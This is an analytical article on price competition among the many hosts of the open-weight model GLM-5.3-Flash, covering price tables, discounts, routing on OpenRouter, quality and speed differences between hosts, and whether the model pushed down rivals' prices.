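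The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the simplest theory of price competition in 1883. Suppose two hosts each spend 5 cents to produce a million tokens and charge 10 cents for them. If one host cuts its price to 9 cents, it takes all the customers, so the other cuts to 8. Even with only two hosts, this continues until the price is close to 5 cents, where another cut would mean selling at a loss.

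The theory assumes that the products are identical, that customers see every price and can switch freely, and that each seller can serve the whole market. The last assumption matters a lot for AI, because a host whose GPUs are fully used cannot take on more customers and so gains nothing from lowering its price.

Flash is a good test case. Every host can download the same weights, and most accept requests in the same format.

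### What hosts charge

The table lists selected prices per million tokens and what the earlier 40-call coding job would cost at each. Prices dated 3 November come from OpenRouter. Of the others, Zhipu's were recorded by Artificial Analysis, and the rest come from the hosts' own pages.

| Host | Date | Fresh input | Cached input | Output | 40-call job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkbloom | 3 November | $0.065 | $0.012 | $0.18 | $0.058 |
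| Telnyx (launch discount) | 27 August | $0.075 | $0.015 | $0.25 | $0.073 |
| GMICloud (marked 50% off) | 3 November | $0.075 | $0.015 | $0.25 | $0.073 |
| Tenstorrent | 3 November | $0.075 | $0.015 | $0.25 | $0.073 |
| Near AI | 3 November | $0.08 | $0.012 | $0.50 | $0.074 |
| Novita (marked 44% off) | 3 November | $0.084 | $0.0168 | $0.28 | $0.081 |
| Qubrid AI | undated | $0.0863 | $0.0172 | $0.29 | $0.084 |
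| CoreWeave | 3 November | $0.12 | $0.02 | $0.38 | $0.102 |
| Relace | 3 November | $0.0313 | $0.03 | $0.0846 | $0.109 |
| Sail Research | 3 November | $0.175 | $0.0225 | $0.625 | $0.130 |
| Zhipu | 1 December | $0.15 | $0.03 | $0.50 | $0.146 |
| Cloudflare | August | $0.15 | $0.03 | $0.50 | $0.146 |
| DeepInfra | 5 December | $0.15 | $0.03 | $0.50 | $0.146 |
| Wafer | 3 November | $0.044 | $0.043 | $0.20 | $0.160 |
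| Inceptron | 3 November | $0.16 | $0.04 | $0.60 | $0.185 |

The other hosts charging the same price as Zhipu on 3 November included Together, Fireworks, Baseten, Nebius, Mistral and Cohere. Mistral and Cohere also develop their own models, which compete with Zhipu's.

The price of fresh input is a poor guide to the bill. OpenRouter advertises Flash at $0.0313 for input and $0.0846 for output, which are Relace's rates. Relace's fresh input costs 79% less than Zhipu's, but its cached input costs the same, so the coding job is only 25% cheaper. Wafer's fresh input costs less than a third as much as Zhipu's, but it gives almost no discount for cached text, and the job costs more than at list price. Sail Research looks expensive and is actually cheaper than Zhipu for this job. (These costs assume that every host's cache works equally well.)

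Prices can also differ between a host's own site and a marketplace. DeepInfra, for instance, has been listed on a marketplace at $0.09 for input and $0.30 for output. Its own page showed $0.15 and $0.50 at launch and again on 5 December, so the lower price was either temporary or wrong. SiliconFlow and Doubleword also show the list price on their own pages. Qubrid AI advertises 20% off a "list price" of $0.11 and $0.36, but Zhipu's list price in dollars is higher.

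### Which discounts lasted

Telnyx's half-price offer ended on 9 September, the same day as Zhipu's. Novita also charged half price during the launch to customers who reached it through Hugging Face, according to a 2 September snapshot from CloudPrice, a price comparison site. Nebius, FriendliAI and Together were already charging the full list price.

By 28 October, CloudPrice showed Novita at full price on the same route, but on 3 November OpenRouter listed it at 44% off, so some discounts come and go. OpenRouter marked three other hosts as discounted that day: GMICloud by 50%, StreamLake by 41% and Phala by 25%. All four had cut their prices from $0.15 and $0.50. OpenRouter did not mark the other 14 hosts below list price as discounted, which suggests that their prices are meant to last.

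Neither Zhipu nor DeepInfra had changed its list price by 1 December, but DeepInfra's page listed the model in 8-bit precision at launch and in 4-bit precision in December. 4-bit weights are smaller and usually cheaper to serve, so DeepInfra may have lowered its costs without lowering its price.

The number of hosts grew quickly and then seems to have levelled off. CloudPrice listed 7 providers on 2 September and 20 on 28 October. Artificial Analysis counted 26 on 5 November and 22 on 1 December. These counts differ from OpenRouter's because each site tracks a different set of companies.

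### Why so many charge Zhipu's price

One explanation is that hosts use the developer's price as a convenient reference point. A new host can adopt Zhipu's three published prices instead of working out what customers will pay. Hosts with different chips, rents and electricity bills would be unlikely to arrive at the same three prices independently. Telnyx also copied the size and end date of Zhipu's discount.

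Several hosts also matched Zhipu's prices on its more expensive models. TokenMonopoly's *Best value GLM 5 API providers* compares the monthly cost of 150 million input tokens and 30 million output tokens. In June, nine of 19 hosts, including Zhipu, charged $246 for these tokens on GLM-5. In *Best value GLM 5.1 API providers*, eight of 21 charged $342 on GLM-5.1. The same tokens would cost $37.50 on Flash at list price. Fireworks, Friendli, Parasail and Together AI matched Zhipu's price on all three models.

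The pattern also holds for other developers' models. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied popular open models in the last quarter of 2025 and found that most listed prices were within 5% of the developer's. The data came from AI Ping, a Chinese service that routes requests between hosts. Several of the researchers work for the company that runs AI Ping, and they disclose this conflict of interest.

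A second possibility is that the prices of $0.15 and $0.50 are already close to what some hosts spend. A host with hardware costs as low as those SemiAnalysis estimates for GLM-5.3 would still have a good margin on Flash.

A small host that rents its GPUs might not. Vultr, a cloud company, advertises Nvidia B200 GPUs from $3.50 an hour each, or $28 for a server with eight. Its performance chart for Flash on such a server peaks at about 57,000 tokens per second, or 205 million an hour. At full load, the rent comes to about 14 cents per million tokens. If most of those tokens were fresh input, the list price would barely cover the rent.

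DeepInfra's prices also suggest that hosts have less room to cut prices on Flash. DeepInfra sells fresh input for GLM-5.3 at $0.56, 60% below Zhipu's price, but charges full price for Flash. Still, hosts such as Tenstorrent charge half the list price without calling it a promotion. Either their costs are well below $0.15 and $0.50, or they are willing to lose money to attract customers.

Scarce capacity is a third possible reason. Cloudflare planned to remove Flash partly to make room for other models, and Doubleword warns that its capacity for immediate replies is limited. But if capacity were scarce everywhere, some hosts would probably raise prices when demand was high, and GMICloud would have little reason to offer 50% off. Scarcity probably affects some hosts at some times of day.

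Many customers want one supplier for several services. A company that already keeps its data with Databricks may prefer to run the model there too, with one contract and one bill. Databricks charged the list price in October, and Microsoft's Azure charged 25% more, at $0.188 and $0.625. Customers who pay Azure's price could easily find a cheaper host, so they are presumably paying for convenience or for terms their company has already approved.

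Of the four reasons, the reference price has the strongest evidence because it is the only one that explains why hosts choose exactly the same prices. The other three help explain why hosts can keep charging those prices. Scarce capacity and customer loyalty both allow a host to charge more than its costs, so public prices can't be used to tell them apart. Doing so would require data on how busy each host's GPUs are and how many customers leave when a rival cuts its price.

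### The same weights, a different service

Much of the competition among hosts of Flash is about speed. On 3 November, the 16 hosts that charged list price had a median output speed of about 112 tokens per second. The 18 cheaper hosts had a median of about 52, so a customer who pays half the list price may wait about twice as long for the same output. These medians use the faster option for each host that had two.

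Zhipu ran the model at 47 tokens per second, while Together reached 135 at the same price. Together's offer also competes with Zhipu's faster version, FlashX, which costs $0.37 for input and $1.25 for output. FlashX can reach 200 tokens per second, but many customers would probably accept 135 for less than half the price. Fireworks also has a faster tier, which runs at 157 tokens per second and costs 50% more than the list price.

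Uptime also varies among hosts, and a higher price does not guarantee better uptime. Relace, the host with the lowest advertised price, had an uptime of 80% over three days, and Darkbloom had 92%. AtlasCloud and SiliconFlow, both at list price, had about 96%, while Tenstorrent had 100% at half the list price.

Some hosts shorten the context window. Featherless launched Flash with a window of 256,000 tokens instead of about a million and said it was working to expand it. The 40-call coding job would fit, because its longest prompt is 166,000 tokens. An 80-call session would reach 326,000 tokens, so a customer running one could not use Featherless unless the agent dropped or summarized some of its history.

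Customers who can wait pay less. Doubleword charges $0.11 for input and $0.38 for output if the reply can arrive later, and $0.08 and $0.25 if it can take up to 24 hours. Mistral also halves its normal price for batch requests. Delayed replies suit jobs like sorting a million old support tickets overnight, but not a coding agent that needs each answer before it can take the next step.

Requiring that text be processed in a particular region can remove most of the competition. For customers who need processing in Europe, OpenRouter's regional service listed only one host for Flash, Inceptron, at $0.16 and $0.60. The service requires a business plan, and if Inceptron is unavailable, the request fails instead of going to another host.

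### Whether the answers are as good

Two hosts can serve the same model and still give answers of different quality. A host may compress the weights, shorten the context, limit the model's reasoning, or process its tool calls incorrectly. Customers may not notice, because a slightly worse answer looks much like a normal one.

In August 2025, software developer Simon Willison wrote that one open model had scored differently on different hosts in Artificial Analysis's tests. Seven set-ups scored 93.3%, Amazon 83.3%, Azure 80.0% and CompactifAI 36.7%. CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models. Most of the top scorers appeared to be using the latest version of vLLM, so outdated software may explain some of the other gaps.

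Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a regular test of hosts' accuracy in August. It runs the official weights on its own machines, following the developer's instructions, and compares each host's answers with that reference. In its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*, a score of 100% means that a host matches the reference. The December chart of Flash's hosts leaves out any that score below 90%.

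OpenRouter's own published checks include GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, on which Flash scored 92.5% on Darkbloom, 88.1% on Zhipu's API and 82.7% on Baseten. Darkbloom, the cheapest of the three, scored highest, but the test has only 198 questions, so gaps of this size could be partly luck. Zhipu and Baseten scored nearly the same on a test of tool use, at 77.2% and 76.1%.

The most detailed study is *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, by He, Wen and colleagues (2026). They sent the same tasks to different hosts of six open models through a marketplace, specifying the host for each request. Flash was not among the six. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, the most expensive host charged 8.8 times as much as the cheapest.

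More expensive hosts tended to respond faster. The median correlation between price and response time was −0.61, where −1 would mean that a higher price always came with a faster response. Price had almost no correlation with the accuracy of answers (0.05) and none with availability.

The differences also depended on the task. On maths problems, hosts of Llama 3.3 70B scored between 40% and 75%. One host of that model was close to the others on general knowledge but did very badly on problems that needed several steps of reasoning. A customer who tested it with a few factual questions would have missed this weakness.

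### How a router chooses a host

A router such as OpenRouter removes much of the work of comparing hosts and tries another host when one fails. On the day of the November snapshot, OpenRouter delivered 99.90% of requests for Flash successfully, compared with an estimated 96.77% if it had not switched hosts.

OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* says that, by default, the router first looks for hosts that have had no major outage in the last 30 seconds. It then picks one of the cheapest at random, with each host weighted by the inverse square of its price, so a host at half the price is four times as likely to get a request. If one host charged half as much as 16 others, it would get 20% of the requests and each of the others would get 5%.

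This gives hosts a strong reason to cut prices, but not all the way to cost. If *p* is a host's price and *c* is its serving cost, its profit under this rule is roughly proportional to:

*(p − c) ÷ p²*

This is highest when *p* is twice *c*. A host that charged less would win more requests but earn too little on each to increase its profit. The calculation assumes that the host has spare capacity and many rivals, and that customers keep the default setting. OpenRouter also considers only the "lowest-cost candidates", without giving a cut-off, so the pressure to cut prices could be stronger than the calculation suggests.

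Customers can change the rule by adding a suffix to the model's name. ":floor" sends requests to the cheapest host first, which is much closer to Bertrand's theory, and ":nitro" sends them to the fastest. Customers can also set a maximum price, exclude particular hosts, require a certain precision or use only hosts that don't keep prompts, and each of these filters leaves fewer hosts to compete for the request.

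When a request includes tools, however, OpenRouter first ranks hosts by how well they handle tool calls and considers price only among hosts of similar quality. Flash's two biggest users on OpenRouter were the agents Claude Code, with 5.74 trillion tokens, and Hermes, with 3.93 trillion. Both rely on tools, so a low price probably brings a host less of Flash's traffic than the default rule suggests.

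Caching also discourages switching hosts. If the 40-call job moved to a new host halfway through, that host would have to process 86,000 tokens of history from scratch. At list prices, this adds about one cent, or 7% of the cost of the job. The survey *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that caching can be worth more to a host as a way of keeping customers than as a reason to cut prices. With Flash, this added cost is small enough that moving to a half-price host would still save money.

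### How much customers save by switching

He and colleagues looked for the cheapest host that was available more than 90% of the time and whose accuracy was within five percentage points of the best host's. Choosing that host cut the cost by a median of 50% compared with the most expensive one. The cheapest host regardless of availability or accuracy was more than five points less accurate than the best in 28% of cases, and the most expensive host was in 17%.

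The savings often came with a longer wait. In the median case, the slowest 5% of responses took at least 7.8 times as long on the cheapest acceptable host as on the fastest. That delay might be fine for overnight work but very noticeable in a chat.

The cheapest acceptable host also changed over time, even though prices mostly stayed the same. It was different in 4 of 17 cases after 13 days, and it changed in 2 of 18 over the next 30 days. Hosts had left the market, become overloaded, recovered from problems or started giving worse answers. A company that compares hosts only once could end up with a bad one.

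Li and colleagues estimated savings from real traffic. For about 1.5 million requests to Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, routing reduced the bill by 37.8%, from 7,355 yuan at the developer's prices to 4,577 yuan. For DeepSeek-V3.2, routing raised the average output speed by about 90%. They did not check whether the answers were equally good, so some of the savings could have come from worse service.

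Many customers care more about speed than about these savings. In the AI Ping data, 77.1% of default routing set-ups favoured performance. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that overall demand responded little to price, though hobbyists and some developers moved readily to cheaper models. That study compares models more than hosts, but its finding is consistent with the AI Ping data. If most customers stay when a rival is cheaper, a host loses little by keeping Zhipu's price.

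Routers also handled little money until recently. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) estimates that revenue on OpenRouter rose from about $85,000 a day in January 2025 to more than $200,000 in April. By June 2026, OpenRouter reported 100 trillion tokens a month. Even at Flash's low blended price of $0.10 per million, those tokens would cost about $10 million a month, or more than $300,000 a day. As more traffic goes through routers, hosts that charge the list price will find it harder to keep customers unless they are faster or more reliable than cheaper hosts.

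## What it means for the prices of other models

Prices for small and mid-sized models fell in the second half of 2026, and competition from Chinese open models is probably one reason. The effect of GLM-5.3-Flash itself is harder to establish. OpenAI made its steepest cut four weeks before Flash came out, and both OpenAI and DeepSeek attributed their September cuts to more efficient technology. The most powerful closed models stayed far more expensive than Flash.

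### The argument in five steps

The case for a wider effect on prices goes like this:

1. Anyone may host an open-weight model, so its developer cannot keep the price high.
2. When an American company hosts the model, American buyers have fewer reasons to avoid it.
3. Buyers see the model as a substitute for more expensive ones.
4. They switch when the price difference is large enough.
5. The makers of the more expensive models therefore have to cut their prices or lose sales.

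The argument can hold for only part of the market. A company that sorts a million support tickets a month may accept any model that does the job, but an investment bank that wants the strongest model available will pay for it, and a cheap model from Zhipu won't affect that sale.

### Open weights limit what a developer can charge

DeepSeek's V4 Flash is a better test of this than GLM-5.3-Flash, because DeepSeek tried to raise its price. LatePost reported that in August DeepSeek raised the output price from 2 yuan per million tokens to 4.5, and to 9 at peak hours. On 10 September, DeepSeek replaced V4 Flash on its own API with a new model, V4.1-Flash (DeepSeek, 2026).

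Other hosts kept selling the old model, V4 Flash. On 4 December, it cost $0.045 for fresh input and $0.27 for output on OpenRouter, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek cuts V4 Flash input price by 65.4%* (2026). That is about a tenth of Cloudflare's August price for input and a fifth of its price for output. The headline attributes the price to DeepSeek, but DeepSeek had retired the model, so the price more likely came from outside hosts.

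V4 Flash's price was also unstable. Fresh input cost $0.046 on 2 December, $0.13 on 3 December and $0.045 on 4 December. A buyer can expect the model to be cheap but can't budget from any single day's price.

The MIT licence allows others to sell GLM-5.3-Flash, and 36 hosts on OpenRouter offer it. Permission to sell a model doesn't guarantee that a host can sell it cheaply. V4.1-Flash is also free to download, but it has 552 billion parameters, and DeepSeek invites anyone planning a deployment with 2,000 GPUs and a storage cluster to get in touch. Smaller hosts can run such models too, though probably not at DeepSeek's cost per token.

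### American hosts and American buyers

American companies were already using Chinese models heavily before Cloudflare listed Flash. On OpenRouter, Chinese models handled 4.5% of American companies' tokens in the first half of 2025 and at least 30% in every week after 8 February 2026, peaking at 46%. These figures come from 许's *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI，OpenRouter平台占比一度达到46%*, which retells a report by the American broadcaster CNBC.

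华尔街见闻's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增* also uses OpenRouter data but gives a higher share, about 58% in July after briefly reaching 63% in the first week of the month. The two reports may cover different weeks or define an American company differently. Either way, the share grew severalfold in about a year.

However, OpenRouter's customers are not typical, because they chose a service whose main purpose is to make switching between models easy. A hospital that buys its AI through a Microsoft contract, for example, does not appear in the data.

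The figures also don't show that American hosting caused the growth. OpenRouter classifies a model as Chinese by its developer, but it can send requests for that model to a host in China, Singapore or the United States. Isolating the effect of American hosting would require a period when only Chinese hosts offered the model. Flash had almost no such period, because Cloudflare and Telnyx both listed it within about a day of its release.

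Companies in regulated industries should care most about who receives their text. LaunchLemonade, a platform that provides AI agents to such companies, told CNBC that Claude and ChatGPT were still its most used models but that GLM-5.2 had reached the top five. Its chief executive, Cien Solon, said that companies with more developed AI strategies were increasingly willing to use Chinese models for particular jobs. (LaunchLemonade sells access to these models, so it has an interest in saying so.)

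American hosting probably wins over buyers who worried mainly about their data. It won't satisfy a buyer who distrusts the weights themselves, or a government agency that bans Chinese models wherever they run.

### A substitute for which models?

Cloudflare advertises Flash as "approaching Claude Opus 4.8" on coding and agent benchmarks, which invites customers to use it in place of a much more expensive model. Cloudflare's best evidence for such a substitution comes from an older model, Kimi K2.5. Chen and colleagues reported that moving an internal security agent to Kimi cut its cost by 77%. The agent did useful work, finding more than 15 confirmed problems in a single codebase.

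The comparison is partly hypothetical because Cloudflare only estimated the cost of the proprietary model. Its estimate works out to about 94 cents per million tokens, and the saving reduces this to about 22 cents, or $550,000 a year. At Flash's list prices, the same number of tokens would cost between $106,000 and $259,000 a year, depending on the mix of input and output.

In June 2026, Lindy, an American AI start-up, moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek. Its chief executive, Flo Crivello, told CNBC that costs had plunged, and he expected to save millions of dollars within months. Lindy's product is built on AI models, so much of its spending depended on their prices. For a company that spends 1% of its budget on AI, the same percentage saving might not justify testing a new model.

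The more capable a model is, the harder it is to replace with a cheaper one. Justin Summerville of OpenRouter said that open Chinese models cost 60% to 90% less than the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI and had proved useful for all but the most complex tasks. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, estimated that the best Chinese models were six to nine months behind the best American ones.

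A cheap model can help sell an expensive one. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) suggests using its strongest GPT-5.6 model, Sol, to plan a coding job and its cheapest, Luna, to write and test the code. A team could use Flash instead of Luna. If that made the whole project affordable, the team might buy more of Sol.

### How readily buyers switch

LatePost reports that calls to V4 Flash on OpenCode halved after DeepSeek raised its price in August, and concludes that users of lightweight models are sensitive to price. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had taken the opposite view in a leaked recording, saying that demand for intelligence was not elastic.

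The numbers suggest that both have a point. Half of the calls disappeared, which is a large response. But the off-peak output price was 2.25 times as high as before. If the remaining calls were as long as the old ones, DeepSeek's income from output on OpenCode rose by an eighth:

*0.5 × 2.25 = 1.125*

At peak hours, when the price was 4.5 times as high, income from output would have more than doubled. DeepSeek also had only half as many calls to serve. It had said it raised the price because computing power was scarce and long periods of low prices would erode its cash flow. On these figures, the increase helped with both problems.

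From 20 August, OpenCode was giving away Ox Alpha, the test version of GLM-5.3-Flash, with almost no limit on use. Some of V4 Flash's users may have left for the free model and would have done so even at the old price, so the price rise alone probably doesn't account for all of the halving.

Flash itself lost users when it stopped being free. OpenRouter handled about 23.2 trillion tokens of Ox Alpha in a week in August. In the week to 22 November, it handled 12.2 trillion tokens of GLM-5.3-Flash, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. Overall traffic on the platform grew a great deal between those weeks, so Flash's share fell even more.

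*State of AI*, the study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found a weaker response to price. Models priced 10% lower were used only about 0.5% to 0.7% more. But this compares different models, and the expensive ones tend to be better, so a seller can't use it to predict what would happen if one model's price fell 10% and its quality stayed the same.

*Demand for LLMs* found that some new models mainly took users from existing models, while others mainly attracted new use, and that many apps used several models at once. Chinese models' share can therefore grow because people are doing more with AI, without OpenAI or Anthropic losing sales.

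Many companies may also not notice what they could save. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts*, reports a July survey of 170 businesses with more than 100 employees, in which only 47% said they rigorously tracked the cost of AI computing and the return on it. Even among those running AI at scale, the share was 56%.

### Tokens are not sales

By autumn, Chinese models processed several times as many tokens on OpenRouter as American ones. The September row comes from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter*, and the November row comes from a later Yicai Global report.

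| Week | All models | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–13 September 2026 | 127 trillion | 61.2 trillion | 21.8 trillion |
| 16–22 November 2026 | 210 trillion | 111.2 trillion | 19.2 trillion |

The November totals for the two countries cover only the nine most used models, and the September ones probably do too. They leave out dozens of less popular models, which together handled 38% of the traffic in November. American models might do better in that group.

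On one day in November, GLM-5.3-Flash ranked third, with 5.8% of all tokens. Two versions of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash ranked above it, with a combined 38%, so most of the pressure on other models' prices that day came from DeepSeek.

American companies do worse in the table's token counts than in income. In the November row, the Chinese models handled 5.8 times as many tokens as the American ones. The American models still brought in more money if they cost on average more than 5.8 times as much per token, which is quite possible given the large price differences. Yicai Global also notes that foreign models remain competitive where customers pay for high-value work, and that Chinese companies have trouble turning their traffic into income.

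OpenRouter's figures also leave out most of the market: developers' own APIs, the big cloud platforms, private servers and consumer apps. OpenAI and Anthropic sell mainly through those channels.

### Prices went up first

For much of 2026, the news was about price rises, including in China. The table shows prices per million output tokens.

| When | Model | Earlier price | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
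| April | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | about $15 (GPT-5.4) | $30 |
| By June | Zhipu's GLM-5.2 | 8–16 yuan (GLM-4.7) | 28 yuan |
| July | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | less than a third as much (Kimi K2.6) | 100 yuan |
| August | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2 yuan | 4.5 yuan, 9 at peak |
| August | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6 yuan | 13.5 yuan, 27 at peak |
| September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | $20, on promotion (GPT-5.6 Sol) | $50 |

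The GPT-5.5 price comes from Doolpa's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 With State-of-the-Art Agentic Coding* (2026), and Zhipu's older prices come from token-plan.pages.dev, an unofficial list. 爱范儿's *GPT-6新模型掀桌 “白菜价”杀进DeepSeek腹地* (2026) gives the price of Astra, and LatePost gives the rest of the new Chinese prices. Only the DeepSeek rows show a price increase for the same model. The other rows compare a new model with an older one, so some of the increase pays for better performance.

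GLM-5.3-Flash cost 2.8 yuan for output, which was less than DeepSeek V4 Flash cost after its August price increase but more than DeepSeek's model had cost in July. A Chinese developer who paid 2 yuan in the spring would not have seen GLM-5.3-Flash as a price cut. LatePost treats the launch as an attempt to win the customers DeepSeek lost by raising its price, which fits the timing and the price.

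Flash did not lower Zhipu's own lowest price either, since in June the company still offered an older model, GLM-4.7-Flash, for free. GLM-4.5-Air cost almost the same as the new Flash, from 0.8 yuan for input and 2 yuan for output, but Flash gave customers a better model for that money.

### What rivals did in the autumn

Some of the price cuts that followed were large. Prices in the next table are per million tokens of fresh input and output.

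| When | Model | Earlier price | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol (promotion) | $5 / $30 | $4 / $20 |
| **26 August** | **GLM-5.3-Flash released** | | **$0.15 / $0.50** |
| 10 September | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, off-peak | 1.5 / 4.5 yuan (V4 Flash) | 1 / 4 yuan |
| September | Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro | $1 / $3 (V2.5 Pro) | $0.435 / $0.87 |
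| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 (GPT-5.6 Luna) | $0.10 / $0.50 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | $4 / $20 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | $2 / $10 |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $5 / $25 (Opus 5) | $4 / $20 |

The OpenAI prices for July and August come from a post on its developer forum, *Sol now costs over 20% less*. The September prices in dollars come mainly from *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026), and DeepSeek's September prices in yuan come from 爱范儿. OpenAI confirmed to Franzen that the GPT-6 prices were permanent.

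SnipVote's *Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an AI-written summary of a post by Willison, reports that Anthropic also lowered the price of reading cached text by 60%. If that is right, Anthropic's cut was bigger than it looks, and the 40-call coding job would cost about $2.14 on Opus 5.5 and $3.51 on Opus 5, a saving of 39%. Anthropic had already decided in August to make the introductory price of its mid-range Claude Sonnet 5, $2 and $10, permanent.

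Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash cost $0.75 for input and $3.75 for output through 31 December. Both prices are due to double on 1 January 2027. Even with the discount, input costs five times as much as on GLM-5.3-Flash, and output costs 7.5 times as much. Google's decision to announce the increase in advance suggests that it doesn't feel it has to match Chinese prices.

In September, Alibaba charged $2 for input and $6 for output on its flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, which is more than Zhipu charged for GLM-5.3. So a month after Flash's release, a Chinese company could charge 12 times Flash's output price for a stronger model. This one price doesn't show whether Alibaba was raising or lowering what it charged.

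Even after DeepSeek's cut, off-peak output on V4.1-Flash cost 4 yuan, twice the price of V4 Flash before August. From 14 September, DeepSeek sent requests for the larger V4 Pro to V4.1-Flash and charged the lower V4.1-Flash rates. V4 Pro customers therefore saw their off-peak output price fall from 13.5 yuan to 4, below even the original 6.

### Did Flash cause the cuts?

The order of events counts against that view, and the 40-call coding job shows why. The table assumes that every model uses the same number of tokens and caches equally well.

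| Price date | Model | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|
| Before 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.74 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.148 |
| 26 August | GLM-5.3-Flash | $0.146 |
| 10 September | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, peak | $0.118 |
| 10 September | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, off-peak | $0.059 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | about $0.07 |

OpenAI had brought the job down to 15 cents four weeks before Zhipu released Flash. If anything, Zhipu matched OpenAI. Two weeks after that, DeepSeek undercut both of them, mostly by charging just $0.003 per million cached tokens at off-peak hours. (The last row assumes that cached input costs a tenth of fresh input on GPT-6 Luna, as it did on GPT-5.6 Luna.)

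Models with the same price can differ in capability. 爱范儿, for instance, considers V4.1-Flash clearly more capable than GPT-6 Luna. But buyers who preferred an American model could already get a cheap one for simple work before GLM-5.3-Flash existed.

OpenAI attributed its July price cuts to greater efficiency and did not mention competitors. According to its announcement, work on low-level code reduced the cost of serving the model by 20%, and experiments made token generation more than 15% more efficient. Together these would lower the cost by about 30% (1 − 0.8 ÷ 1.15), while Luna's price fell by 80%. The rest of the cut may come from the years of other improvements that OpenAI also mentions, or OpenAI may have accepted a smaller margin on Luna, as Zhipu probably did on Flash's input.

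The best reason to think competition played a part is that a company with no serious rivals could have kept the savings. Several observers pointed to Chinese models at the time. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that cheaper Chinese open models had put more pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to show that their own models were worth the extra cost. In *OpenAI cuts price of GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra*, Constellation Research expected price pressure from American open models as well as Chinese ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut* made the comparison in its headline. All three articles responded to the July cuts, so they must have been referring to models earlier than GLM-5.3-Flash.

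DeepSeek gave a similar explanation in September. V4.1-Flash uses only 8 billion parameters for each input token and 16 billion for each output token, and its cache needs a quarter as much GPU memory as the previous generation's. DeepSeek said it was passing the savings on to users. A 552-billion-parameter model takes longer than two weeks to design and train, so the efficiency was not a response to Flash. But DeepSeek could have chosen the price at the last minute, and its off-peak dollar price for input, $0.15, is the same as Zhipu's. That may be a coincidence, since $0.15 is also close to one yuan.

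The makers of other open models were slow to lower their prices in response. On 1 December, three months after Flash's release, the median price of open models of a similar size was $0.51 for input and $1.84 for output, according to Artificial Analysis. That was still more than three times Flash's price.

Flash competes most directly with Zhipu's own GLM-5.3, which scores only slightly higher and costs about nine times as much per token. Zhipu still charged the full $1.40 and $4.40 for GLM-5.3 in late September, when Franzen compared prices. If Flash didn't force down GLM-5.3's price within a month, it seems very unlikely to quickly affect the prices of Claude or GPT-6 Astra.

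Zhipu also did not cut Flash's price after DeepSeek undercut it. If the argument were right, Flash should then have lost sales, but its traffic on OpenRouter grew by 3% in the week to 22 November. Total traffic grew by 8.2%, so Flash's share fell from about 6.1% to 5.8%. A company can tolerate a slow loss of share for quite a while when the market is growing this fast.

Chinese open models as a group have probably helped lower prices at the cheap end of the market. But Flash entered a price war already under way, and without it DeepSeek would have put much the same pressure on prices from 10 September. Companies that make the strongest models can cut prices, lose sales, or release something better and charge more. OpenAI did the last of these with Astra in the same month that it halved the price of Sol.

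### Who gains

Users gain most, and even those who never try a Chinese model can benefit, because a credible cheap alternative helps them negotiate. A company about to renew a contract with OpenAI can test Flash for a week and bring the results to the meeting. But users also have to do the work of changing models, and they have to do it often in a market where Cloudflare can drop a model after less than three months.

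Hosts keep everything their customers pay them, since the MIT licence requires no royalty. But the revenue is modest and shared among 36 hosts. At list prices, the 12.2 trillion tokens that OpenRouter handled in a week in November would cost between about $500,000 and $1.2 million, depending on the mix of token types. An equal split would give each host between $14,000 and $34,000, before the cost of the GPUs.

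Cloudflare's prices may help explain why it dropped Flash and recommended GLM-5.3. The larger model needs roughly 2.2 to 3.8 times as much computing per token of fresh input, but Cloudflare charges 9.3 times as much per token. A GPU working on fresh input could therefore earn about 2.5 to 4 times as much with GLM-5.3, if enough customers want it. Cloudflare said it dropped Flash to make room for newer models, which is compatible with this explanation.

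Zhipu gets only the revenue from Flash that goes through its own API. Even if it had served every Flash token on OpenRouter, it would have earned between $26 million and $64 million a year from them. Unless it has a private agreement with Cloudflare, it earns nothing from customers there, even if they later move up to GLM-5.3.

A cheap model can also reduce its developer's revenue from more expensive models. A customer who moves from GLM-5.3 to Flash on Zhipu's API pays about a ninth as much for the same tokens. Zhipu makes up the lost revenue only if the customer uses about nine times as many tokens, or if Zhipu earns the difference by using the freed chips elsewhere.

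### Why Zhipu publishes the weights

LatePost attributes the choice to conditions in China. Customers there can pick from many models of similar quality, run open ones themselves or use free credits from cloud companies. A developer cannot charge as if its model were scarce, so Chinese companies compete for traffic with low prices, open weights and compatibility with existing software. On this view, Zhipu gives up little by publishing Flash's weights, because if it kept them private, most of the customers it now loses to other hosts would probably choose DeepSeek.

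People outside China who would never send their text to Zhipu can still use its open weights. They do not pay Zhipu, but they build software around its models, and some may later want its paid products, such as the GLM Coding Plan, the faster FlashX and a version for legal work. Outside developers also improve the free serving software that Zhipu uses, which can lower its costs.

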